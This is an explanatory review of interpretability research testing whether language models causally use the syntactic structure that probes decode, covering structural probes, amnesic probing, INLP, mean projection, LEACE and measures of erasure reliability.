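# Causal tests of whether language models use the syntax that probes find in them

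## Why finding syntax in a model does not show that the model uses it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words based on the surrounding text. It is trained on text without explicit grammar rules, yet a good model puts verbs in the right form and matches pronouns to the right nouns. For most of a decade, researchers have searched the internal states of these models for the sentence structures that linguists describe. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from the larger model's internal states.

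*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models. Of the 147 studies with probing results, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though a bias towards publishing positive results may have raised the figure. Only 19% of the studies changed anything inside a model to test the effect. Probing alone does not show that a model uses syntax, because its internal states can encode a property that plays no part in its predictions.

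### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each word (or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every vector. A word's hidden state at a given layer is its vector at that point.

Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add to each word's vector. An attention head moves information between words. For each word, it computes weights over the other words available to it, then adds a mixture of information from the words with high weights to the word's vector. An MLP works on each word separately. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a fixed vector in proportion to that response. So if a verb's form depends on a noun five words back, some attention head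 has to carry information from the noun. After the last layer, the model converts a hidden state into a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

Models differ in which words can affect a hidden state. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a masked model, trained to predict missing words in a text from the words on both sides. GPT-2 (from OpenAI) and the Pythia family (from EleutherAI) are left-to-right models, which predict each word using only the words before it. These models are small and old by present standards, but their weights are public, and much of the evidence comes from them. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results that Graichen and colleagues collected.

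### Dependency trees and two sentences

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. In "the keys to the cabinet are", each "the" depends on its noun, "to" depends on "cabinet", "cabinet" depends on "keys", and the subject "keys" depends on the verb "are". Annotation schemes differ over some of these links, but the differences don't matter here. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Keys" and "are" are one link apart, while "cabinet" and "are" are two links apart even though they are adjacent in the sentence.

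English verbs match their subjects in number, which is called subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys". "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun near the verb whose number differs from the subject's. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce "is", so the sentence distinguishes a rule based on structure from the simplest rule based on word order.

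The other sentence is "even though the band left the party went on". Up to "party", a reader can take the party to be what the band left. But "went" needs a subject, which can only be "the party", so "left" has no object. In a syntax tree, "party" attaches to "left" in the first reading and to "went" in the second. If a model represents such a tree and relies on it, switching this attachment in the model's internal representation should change the probability of "went".

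### The structural probe

A probe for a single label, such as part of speech, needs only to sort hidden states into classes. A whole tree is harder to find in a set of vectors. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, reduced the problem to distances. Anyone who has the tree distance between every pair of words can redraw the tree, apart from the direction of its links, by joining all pairs at distance one. Hidden states carry a great deal besides syntax, so distances between whole vectors would be a poor guide. The structural probe therefore looks for a linear map, a matrix B, into a space where the distances do match:

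$$d(i,j)^2 = (B(h_i - h_j))^T (B(h_i - h_j))$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states of words i and j at one layer, and the right-hand side is the squared length of their difference after the mapping. Training adjusts only B and keeps the language model fixed. It minimises the absolute difference between the squared distance and the true tree distance, summed over all pairs of words and divided by the square of the sentence's length.

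In a small example of the procedure, with invented numbers and the short words left out, B maps "keys" to (0, 0), "cabinet" to (0.9, 0.2) and "are" to (0.1, 1.1).

| Pair | Squared distance | Distance in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| keys, cabinet | 0.9² + 0.2² = 0.85 | 1 |
| keys, are | 0.1² + 1.1² = 1.22 | 1 |
| cabinet, are | 0.8² + 0.9² = 1.45 | 2 |

The last step is to find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words without a loop and has the smallest total distance. This means adding the shortest link first, "keys" to "cabinet", and then "keys" to "are". The remaining link would close a loop, so it is left out, and the result is the correct tree.

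Squaring the distance can work because each link in a tree can be given its own vector of length one, perpendicular to all the others. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two words then equals the number of links between them. Unsquared distances cannot match the number of links once a word has three neighbours.

A variant of the probe predicts a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree, from the squared length of $Bh_i$. Because a head is one link closer to the root than its dependents, depth shows which of two linked words is the head, information that distance leaves out.

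Hewitt and Manning found maps of both kinds for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, but not for their baselines. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the post that accompanied the paper, also tests agreement on four sentences with increasing numbers of attractors. A probe on the sixteenth layer of BERT-large kept the subject and verb close together in all four. The trees had other faults, such as attaching "the" to a verb. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still fits the same formula, with a 64-dimensional target space, at every layer of the models it studies.

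### Decodable is not the same as used

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from hidden states well above chance. The model uses the property if changing its encoding changes the model's predictions in the way we would expect from the grammar. A successful probe shows only that the property is decodable, and even showing that takes some care.

A probe may learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. Researchers keep probes small so that they do not "dig" for information (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021, *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*). *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this problem with a control task. It gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 random tags, the same number as in the real part-of-speech task, and trains probes to predict the tags from ELMo's hidden states. Because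 the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second probe's high control score shows that memorisation could account for much of its accuracy. For dependency links, the control task gave each word a random rule (attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last). The probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher on this task than on the real trees, 93.0% against 92.3%. These results are a good reason to stay with linear probes. But selectivity is a property of the probe, so even a highly selective probe does not show what the model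 does with the syntax it encodes.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, addressed that question by building tasks in which a property could not help. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not separate the answers. A probe for tense reached 82.8% accuracy on one of the networks trained on this data, where chance is 50%. It reached 82.9% on the same type of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

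Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and still about equal. Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial version of the task in which only the first letters of two strings mattered, and inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance. Networks with fewer dimensions encoded less of it, which suggests that networks encode information they don't need partly because they have spare capacity.

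None of these networks was a transformer or a language model, and the result only partly applies to language models. Grammatical number and tense will be useful somewhere to a model that has to predict every word of running text. But a property may still be present for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied. A probe might be able to decode the number of "keys" because the word itself shows it, or because the model needs it for a later pronoun. Probe accuracy does not distinguish these cases from one in which the model uses the number to choose "are".

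### Probe accuracy and grammatical behaviour across 32 models

If probes measured something models rely on, one might expect models whose syntax trees are easier to decode to be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Of these, 21 read left to right (including GPT-2 and Pythia), 7 read in both directions (including BERT's close relative RoBERTa, but not BERT itself), and 4 were of the mixed T5 type.

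Agarwal and colleagues tested the models' grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one detail, only one of them acceptable. BLiMP has 67 test suites of 1,000 pairs each, in 13 groups such as subject-verb agreement. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. To measure syntax inside the model, they trained a structural probe, a variant with an orthogonal map, and a probe that identifies each word's head. They scored each probe at the model's best layer by the share of correct links it recovered from BLiMP's acceptable sentences.

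Any correlation they found might arise only because some models have better hidden states, which help with everything. To rule this out, they also trained a control probe on a task without syntax. It predicts how far apart two words with the same part of speech lie in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context.

Across the whole BLiMP benchmark, the structural probe's score had a slope of 0.133 (p = 0.117) and explained about 5% of the variance. With that slope, a model whose trees were ten points more accurate would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The orthogonal variant did no better, and the head probe's slope was zero. On subject-verb agreement, where syntax should matter most, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and far from significant.

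In one group of suites, which tested whether words like "themselves" agree with their antecedents, the structural probe did explain about 27% of the variance (p = 0.019 after correction for multiple tests). But the control probe, which is unrelated to syntax, explained about 30% of the variance on irregular word forms. With this many comparisons, an isolated positive result is weak evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a finer test on single links between words. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the link that matters joins "prints" to "aggravate". They checked whether a probe found that link in the same sentences where the model preferred the right verb. In three of four difficult test suites, and for most models, the two outcomes matched in only 40 to 60% of cases, about as often as two unrelated coin tosses would.

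With only 32 models, a p-value of 0.117 does not rule out a modest relation between probe scores and BLiMP scores. The study also compared models with one another, which does not test whether any single model uses the syntax it encodes. Each model could use its own encoding of the tree while differences in BLiMP scores came from vocabulary, training data or size. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, the study included no interventions. Its results are strong evidence that a probe's score is a poor measure of grammatical ability, but only weak evidence that models do not use the syntax that probes find.

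The gap also appears when both measurements use the same items. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) studied sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one who leaves, although Mary is the nearer noun. A small Qwen3 model answered 25% of questions about such sentences correctly, while a linear probe recovered the right noun from the model's hidden states 90% of the time. A 14-billion-parameter model in the same family still scored only 58% on a paraphrase task, against 100% for the probe. The benchmark has just 48 items, and the probe figures are the best over many layers and input combinations, so the exact sizes of these gaps are not very reliable, though their direction is plausible.

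Some of the mismatch may come from the probes. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes failed more often on dependencies between distant words and on those deep in the syntax tree. When adverbs put the verb three words away from its subject, accuracy on the subject-verb link fell by about 40 points. For words ten levels down in the tree, the probes did no better than raw distances between hidden states. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) confirms the effect of word distance in several models.

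A single attractor next to the verb was enough to mislead the probes, which tended to link the verb to both nouns. In the worked example, this happens if B maps "are" to (0.5, 0.4). The squared distances from "are" are then 0.20 to "cabinet" and 0.41 to "keys". Both are smaller than the 0.85 between "keys" and "cabinet", so the tree loses the true link between those two words. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training sentences in which most links join neighbouring words, an encoding that no linear map can capture, or errors in the language model itself. Whatever the cause, an edit that relies on such a probe to locate the tree inherits the probe's mistakes.

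### Changing the hidden states

In an intervention, an experimenter changes a model's internal states during a run and then measures its output. Suppose a left-to-right model has processed "the keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a higher probability than "is". An experimenter who suspects that the model relies on an encoding of the subject's number has roughly three options.

Erasure methods, such as amnesic probing, remove the property. The experimenter identifies the directions in the space of hidden states that seem to carry grammatical number and deletes whatever the hidden states contain along them. If the model used that information, its preference for "are" should weaken.

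A counterfactual edit is meant to change the value of one property in the model's representation without changing anything else. If the edit changes the subject's encoded number from plural to singular, "is" should become more probable than "are". This test is more demanding than erasure because the probabilities must shift in the direction grammar requires, which general damage to the model is unlikely to cause. Edits made through structural probes extend the test to syntax trees, for instance by changing "party" from object to subject and checking whether "went" becomes more probable.

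Activation patching needs no probe. The experimenter runs the model on "the key to the cabinet", records the activity of one component, such as an attention head or a hidden state at one layer, and inserts it into the run on "the keys to the cabinet". If this swap alone moves the prediction towards "is", the component is sufficient to shift the choice. To test necessity, the experimenter disables the component and measures how much of the preference for "are" disappears. An advantage of patching is that the model itself produces the inserted values, although for a slightly different sentence.

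All of these tests need a comparison, because a large enough disturbance anywhere will worsen a model's predictions. The standard comparison is a random change of the same size. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) deleted the directions that a probe had found and, for comparison, random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. If the random deletion does as much harm, the harm from deleting the probe's directions is no evidence about syntax.

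If the targeted change shifts the model's predictions in the grammatically expected way and the random change does not, then later computation depends on something in the altered directions. That something may not be exactly the property the probe was trained to find. Directions that carry grammatical number, for example, could also carry other features that correlate with number in the probe's training sentences. An edit can also create a hidden state that ordinary text never produces, and the model's response may then reveal little about how it normally works.

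Null results, in which a model keeps its accuracy while a property is suppressed, are harder to interpret. Ravichander and colleagues thought they could be the more informative kind, because they would show that the model does not need the property for that task. This argument holds only when the suppression is complete, and their own attempts to suppress properties through adversarial training did not fully succeed. Linear erasure can miss a non-linear encoding. It can also remove the property from one word's hidden state while a copy survives at another word, or attention heads in later layers can bring the information back. The experimenter may also have chosen a behaviour that never required the property, as when both nouns before the verb are singular and either would give the right verb form. A null result is therefore stronger evidence if the same tool does change the predictions at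 another layer or in another model.

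## Erasing a syntactic property and measuring the damage

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which gave the method its name, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used erasure to test which properties BERT relies on. When they erased dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and its head (subject, object and so on), BERT's word accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. A 2025 rerun with better tools suggests that most of that fall came from the way they erased the labels, and only a small part from the loss of the labels.

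### How amnesic probing works

The experiment starts with a linear probe. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, the probe amounts to one direction in the space of hidden states. It scores a word by how far its hidden state reaches along that direction, and a high score means plural. To disable the probe, the experimenter subtracts from every hidden state whatever it contains along the direction. If $w$ is the direction, scaled to length one, the edited hidden state is

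$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

After the edit, every word scores zero, so the probe's predictions are no better than guessing. The edit projects each word's vector onto the probe's null space, which is the set of vectors that score zero.

Suppose hidden states had two dimensions, with "keys" at (4, 3), "cabinets" at (11, −3), "key" at (−4, −3) and "cabinet" at (−11, 3). Elazar and colleagues used support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. For these four words, the direction perpendicular to this boundary is (0.8, 0.6). "Cabinets" scores 0.8 × 11 − 0.6 × 3 = 7, so the edit subtracts 7 × (0.8, 0.6) = (5.6, 4.2) and leaves (5.4, −7.2). "Cabinet" moves to (−5.4, 7.2), and "keys" and "key" both move to (0, 0).

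Some information about number remains in the one direction that is left, where "cabinets" and "cabinet" lie on opposite sides, and a new probe can use it to label three of the four words correctly. Because several directions can each carry part of a property, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, use iterative null-space projection (INLP). This procedure trains a probe, removes its directions, and repeats both steps on what remains until no probe succeeds. In the example, a second round removes the last direction and puts all four words at (0, 0), which erases number along with everything else the vectors encoded.

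BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, which leaves more room, but each round removes 41 directions, one for each dependency label. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the newest probe came within one point of the majority level, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. They then passed the edited hidden states through the rest of the model and counted how often its top prediction was the right word. In the main experiments they edited the last layer, so only the final conversion from hidden states to words remained.

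Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One, the random control, removes the same number of randomly chosen directions to measure how much harm any removal of that size would do.

The other control restores the property by attaching to each erased hidden state a short vector that encodes the word's true label, then retraining the output step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, the erasure also removed something that the label cannot replace. Full recovery would put accuracy slightly above its original level, because attaching true labels to intact hidden states raised accuracy by three to four points.

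### What erasure did to BERT

Elazar and colleagues erased six properties: dependency labels, fine-grained and coarse part-of-speech labels, named-entity labels (such as person or place), and the starts and ends of phrases. For example, the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" starts at the first "the" and ends at "cabinet". Before any erasure, BERT's word accuracy was 94.12% on the text for the dependency and part-of-speech tests and 94.00% on the text for the rest.

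| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.50% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
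| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.09% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

The result for dependency labels is much weaker than the 87-point drop makes it look. INLP removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy by only about five points less. Restoring the labels raised accuracy to 73.78%, far short of a full recovery, so the erasure had removed a good deal besides the labels. Elazar and colleagues acknowledged this and attributed it to the large number of directions removed. They still concluded that dependency information matters for word prediction, but these figures support that only weakly.

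The evidence that models use part of speech is stronger. Erasing the coarse tags lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by fewer than five. Restoring the tags brought accuracy to 97.26%.

Erasing phrase boundaries had almost no effect on BERT's predictions. A probe could detect the boundaries with accuracy well above the majority baseline of about 59%, but erasing them slightly raised word accuracy, from 94.00% to 94.21% for phrase starts and 94.32% for phrase ends. BERT's probabilities over the whole vocabulary also barely changed. So phrase boundaries are decodable at the last layer, but the output step does not seem to use them. An earlier layer might still use them, which Elazar and colleagues considered a possible explanation.

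They also compared probe accuracy with damage across the six properties and found practically no correlation (p = 0.871). Agarwal and colleagues later found a weak relation between probe scores and grammar scores across models, which agrees with this result. But six properties are very few, and ranking them by damage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues warned against concluding from their figures that one property matters more than another, since the amount of erasure differed so much.

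### Hidden words and earlier layers

The figures above come from a setting where BERT's input includes the word it has to predict. BERT reaches 94% accuracy mostly by copying that word, so the erasure tests whether copying depends on the property. In the masked setting, where the word is hidden as in BERT's training, accuracy before erasure was 56.98% (57.71% on the text used for phrase boundaries and named entities).

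The masked experiment was uninformative for dependency labels because targeted and random removal both reduced accuracy to 4.67%. INLP removed 820 directions, more than the space has dimensions, which was possible because some of them overlapped. With nothing left in the hidden states, BERT presumably gives the same answer everywhere, and that answer is right 4.67% of the time.

Erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy to 56.89%, and erasing information about where they end lowered it to 56.19%. These figures are 0.6 and 1.1 points below the accuracy after random removal. Differences this small could be noise, but they are in the direction one would expect if BERT made some use of phrases.

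Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags from BERT's hidden states cut its accuracy on masked conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners (words like "the" and "a") from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, predicting "rotate" for "and" or "say" for "of". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of predictions that a tagger classed as nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982. General damage to the hidden states would probably not produce such a specific confusion.

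Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at earlier layers and let the rest of BERT run. Later layers often recovered the erased property. In the unmasked setting, after coarse part of speech was erased from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Later layers recovered less after erasure in the upper half of the network, where probes lost 17 to 46 points.

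The pattern reversed for masked words. After an erasure at the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, not far above the majority level of 32%. A likely reason is that an unmasked word's identity survives the erasure, so later layers can recompute its part of speech, whereas the input doesn't include a masked word's identity.

Because of this recovery, a null result at an early layer does not show that BERT does not use the property. (Redundant copies within one hidden state can also hide a property's role, which is a problem for edits to parse trees too.) Erasing part of speech harmed the prediction of unmasked words most at layer 11, where the drop was 41 points larger than with random removal, although a probe could read part of speech easily at every layer. For masked words, it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. Erasing phrase boundaries had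 the largest effects in the middle layers, at 5 and 7 for phrase starts and 6 for phrase ends. These effects were small, but they are consistent with BERT using phrase boundaries before the last layer.

### Erasing with fewer directions

The figure of 738 of 768 directions does not measure the size of the dependency information in BERT, because the number of directions that iterative erasure removes depends on the procedure and the coordinates as well as on the property. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) show this in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* with a constructed case where a single number determines the property. When they mixed the coordinates in a way that loses no information, the number of directions removed rose from one to two, although one well-chosen direction would have been enough in both versions.

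Mean projection chooses its directions without training a classifier. For each label, it takes the average hidden state of the words with that label, subtracts the average of all other words, and removes the resulting direction. It does this once for each label, so it removes at most 41 directions for 41 labels. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared it with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. A single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the similarities between other words less. Most of INLP's remaining effects appeared after it had already hidden gender, when little was left to remove. A weakness of mean projection is that a few extreme hidden states can skew an average and therefore the direction it removes.

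LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, rests on a proof by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) in *LEACE*. They showed that a linear classifier trained with one of the usual convex losses gains nothing from the hidden states over a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every label. Equivalently, every coordinate of the hidden states has zero covariance with every label.

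One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score over a group of words equals its score at the group's average hidden state. If all groups have the same average hidden state, they also have the same average score. With a convex loss, the spread of scores around that average cannot lower the expected loss, so the classifier can do no better than ignore the hidden state.

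Mean projection can also meet this condition. LEACE is the edit that meets it with the smallest mean squared change to the hidden states:

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all hidden states, and $W$ rescales the space so that hidden states vary equally in every direction. $P$ picks out the part of the rescaled hidden state that covaries with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The four words from before show how the tools differ.

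| Word | Original | INLP, two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (−3.5, 3) |
| cabinets | (11, −3) | (0, 0) | (0, −3) | (3.5, −3) |
| key | (−4, −3) | (0, 0) | (0, −3) | (3.5, −3) |
| cabinet | (−11, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (−3.5, 3) |

The plural words average (7.5, 0) and the singular words (−7.5, 0), so mean projection deletes the first coordinate and keeps the second. LEACE also makes the two averages equal, but it replaces the first coordinate with a value predicted from the second, using the correlation between them. LEACE moves every word by 7.5, while mean projection moves two words by 4 and two by 11. The mean squared change is 56 for LEACE and 69 for mean projection.

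### The same experiment with better tools

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiments for dependency labels and both versions of part of speech. They ran INLP again and compared it with the two newer methods. These are their word accuracies for dependency labels:

| Method | Unmasked, targeted | Unmasked, random | Masked, targeted | Masked, random |
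|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 94.12% | | 56.98% | |
| INLP | 8.74% | 4.67% | 16.96% | 9.24% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 93.98% | 44.61% | 56.70% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 93.71% | 48.20% | 56.54% |

With INLP, random removal now did more damage than targeted removal, so by the standard of the original study there was no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. Fine-grained part of speech, which had comfortably passed the random control in 2020, also failed in the rerun (14.6% against 4.9%). This time INLP needed 765 directions to erase it instead of 585. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to random factors like the initial weights of the classifiers. Because these factors can reverse the result, INLP is not much use when it has to remove most of the space.

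Mean projection and LEACE each removed 41 directions for dependency labels. In the unmasked setting, this lowered accuracy by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. Restoring the true labels brought accuracy to almost 97% after either method, compared with 87% after INLP. On this evidence, dependency labels still matter, but far less than the fall from 94% to 7% suggested.

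LEACE probably gives the better estimate of how much BERT uses the labels, since it did less harm and a new probe scored 14.3% on the labels after either method (always guessing the most common label would score 11.4%). In the masked setting, which is closer to actual prediction, BERT lost about 9 of its 57 points when LEACE erased the labels and about 19 when it erased fine-grained part of speech.

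These figures are more convincing than the old ones, but the random control is now a weaker test. Deleting 41 random directions out of 768 hardly changes a hidden state. In the unmasked setting, the vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the originals (1 means the same direction) after random deletion, compared with 0.92 after LEACE and 0.83 after mean projection. The targeted edits therefore changed the vectors more, even though they removed the same number of directions, and this may explain some of the extra damage. A stricter control would also match the size of the change. The results come from single runs, but the gaps are wide enough that another run would probably not reverse them.

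*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) addresses the difficulty of small removals with a "mnestic" test, which keeps only the directions that a probe has found and deletes the rest. In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, restoring the directions for some labels raised accuracy sharply, much faster than restoring random directions. For one logical property of the context, accuracy rose barely faster than with random directions. Nobody seems to have run this test on BERT's dependency labels.

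The choice of erasure method also affects where in the model a property seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from unmasked BERT, one layer at a time. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, where it removed 360 dimensions but part of speech could still be predicted with accuracy above the majority-class baseline. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, did little harm before layer 8, and did the most at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, after subtracting the effect of the random control.

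LEACE changes hidden states so little that Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer in turn, so later layers could not rebuild the property from an untouched layer. They erased part of speech this way in seven left-to-right models. In LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69.

Part of speech clearly matters to these models too, but the size of the effect is again uncertain. A similar method without LEACE's correction for correlated coordinates raised LLaMA's loss to 3.24. Pythia-12B's loss under LEACE reached 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting words by their frequency alone. A model that lacked only part of speech should not do worse than that, so the repeated edits probably damaged something else as well.

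Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable and because they thought gentler methods were unlikely to find an effect where INLP had found none. That expectation is reasonable, since INLP tends to remove too much, and a more precise method should not do harm where INLP did none. But the null result still comes from one model and one study, and in the unmasked setting it concerns only what the output step reads from the last layer.

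### What else erasure removes, and what it leaves

Amnesic probing assumes that an eraser can remove one property and nothing else, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that erasers built on probes generally cannot do this. They prove that a probe may rely on unrelated features even when the property's own features would allow perfect accuracy.

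The four example words show why. The first coordinate alone separates plural from singular, with a margin of 4 to the nearest words. But the nearest pair, "keys" and "key", also differs in the second coordinate, so the classifier can widen the margin to 5 by tilting its direction towards that coordinate. The projection then removes a mixture of number and whatever the second coordinate encodes.

Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences on classifiers that could not have been using the property. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words like "nobody" or "never". They trained it only on examples that all contained negation words or all lacked them, so negation could not help it predict contradiction, and erasing negation with INLP should not have changed its judgements. But whenever negation and contradiction were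 correlated in the data used for erasure, enough rounds of INLP reduced the classifier to guessing. Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier used negation.

The random control doesn't catch this error, because random directions have no special connection to the task and so do less harm than directions that mix the property with useful features. Mean projection and LEACE avoid the error in the example, where the second coordinate has the same average for both groups. But if a useful feature does differ between the groups on average, they remove that difference too. Returning the true labels is a partial safeguard, because accuracy should not recover if the erasure removed much more than the labels. After the newer methods, accuracy did recover.

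Dependency labels, though, are correlated with part of speech. A word with the determiner relation is nearly always a determiner, and subjects are mostly nouns and pronouns. Erasing dependency labels must therefore also remove some part-of-speech information, and restoring the labels restores much of it, so the label control cannot separate their effects. Some of the 7 to 9 points that BERT lost under LEACE may be due to lost part-of-speech information. Measuring how much would require erasing label distinctions among words of the same part of speech, such as the difference between subject nouns and object nouns. That would be a better test of syntax than any of the erasures so far, though it would still test only the type of each link and not the shape of the tree.

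Erasure can also remove too little. Suppose that along some direction the plural words lie at −1 and 1 and the singular words at −3 and 3. Both groups average zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove and a linear classifier gains nothing from that direction. A non-linear probe can still separate the groups by their distance from zero.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) measured how common such traces are in 13 language models of up to 27 billion parameters. Small neural networks still recovered the erased properties with an average accuracy 18 to 19 points above the majority level after LEACE, and about 14 to 16 points above it after INLP. The paper's own eraser follows a non-linear probe and restricts each edit to directions in which natural hidden states vary. Its best version reduced the excess to below two points. The properties studied were gender, safety and sycophancy (telling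 users what they want to hear), so how much syntax survives linear erasure remains open.

Whether the model can use such traces depends on the computation that follows the edit. At the last layer, the score of each word in the vocabulary is a linear function of the hidden state, so non-linear traces can help little. At earlier layers, much non-linear computation remains, so a null result there is weaker evidence.

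*Refit the Probe* (2026) treats the damage from an incomplete erasure as a lower bound on the damage from a complete one. All of these results could usefully be read this way, but only if the erasure removed nothing else useful to the model. Removing correlated features raises the estimate, while leaving traces of the property lowers it, and there is currently no good way to tell which error is larger for dependency labels.

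### How complete and how selective erasure is

Both kinds of error can be measured, at least roughly. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured them for subject-verb agreement in BERT, using sentences like "the boy with the keys [verb] the door". They tried to change the number of the subject ("boy") in the hidden state at the verb's position without changing the number of the other noun ("keys"). They checked the result with separate validation probes, trained on unedited hidden states from data in which the two nouns' numbers were uncorrelated.

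Completeness measures how fully an edit changes its target. After a perfect erasure, the validation probe should give singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each. If it gives singular a probability of $p$, completeness is $1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$, which is 1 for a perfect erasure and 0 if the probe still gives one option a probability of 1. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the probe's output for the other noun, relative to the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method cannot score well by changing nothing or by erasing everything.

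At BERT's last layer, INLP reached a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. A completeness of 0.33 means that a validation probe still assigns about 83% probability to either singular or plural. A second linear eraser, RLACE, did slightly worse, with a reliability of 0.43. A counterfactual method that flips number instead of erasing it had a reliability of 0.83 and perfect completeness, even though it used the same classifiers as INLP. The two erasers were the least reliable of the six methods at the last layer and at nearly every other layer.

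Canby and colleagues did not test mean projection or LEACE. Their best setting for INLP removed only eight directions, compared with hundreds in the experiments on dependency labels, so the low score reflects a different failure from the one Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found. INLP removed almost everything in 2020, but here it left most of the number information readable to the validation probe.

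The measure may underestimate how well erasure works. English nouns always have grammatical number, so no ordinary sentence produces the hidden state that erasure is meant to create. The validation probes were not trained on such states, so their confident predictions may not reliably show what those states still encode. Canby and colleagues think this probably explains the low scores, and suspect that it would affect any erasure method.

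That would be a fair excuse if the only aim were to hide number from a newly trained probe. But amnesic probing feeds the erased state back into BERT, whose training included no nouns without number either. Any change in BERT's output may be due more to the unusual input than to the loss of number. LEACE makes smaller changes, which may reduce this problem, but it also produces states that correspond to no sentence. Flipping "boy" to "boys" at least has a target that corresponds to an ordinary sentence. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), which applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, compares only counterfactual methods of this kind.

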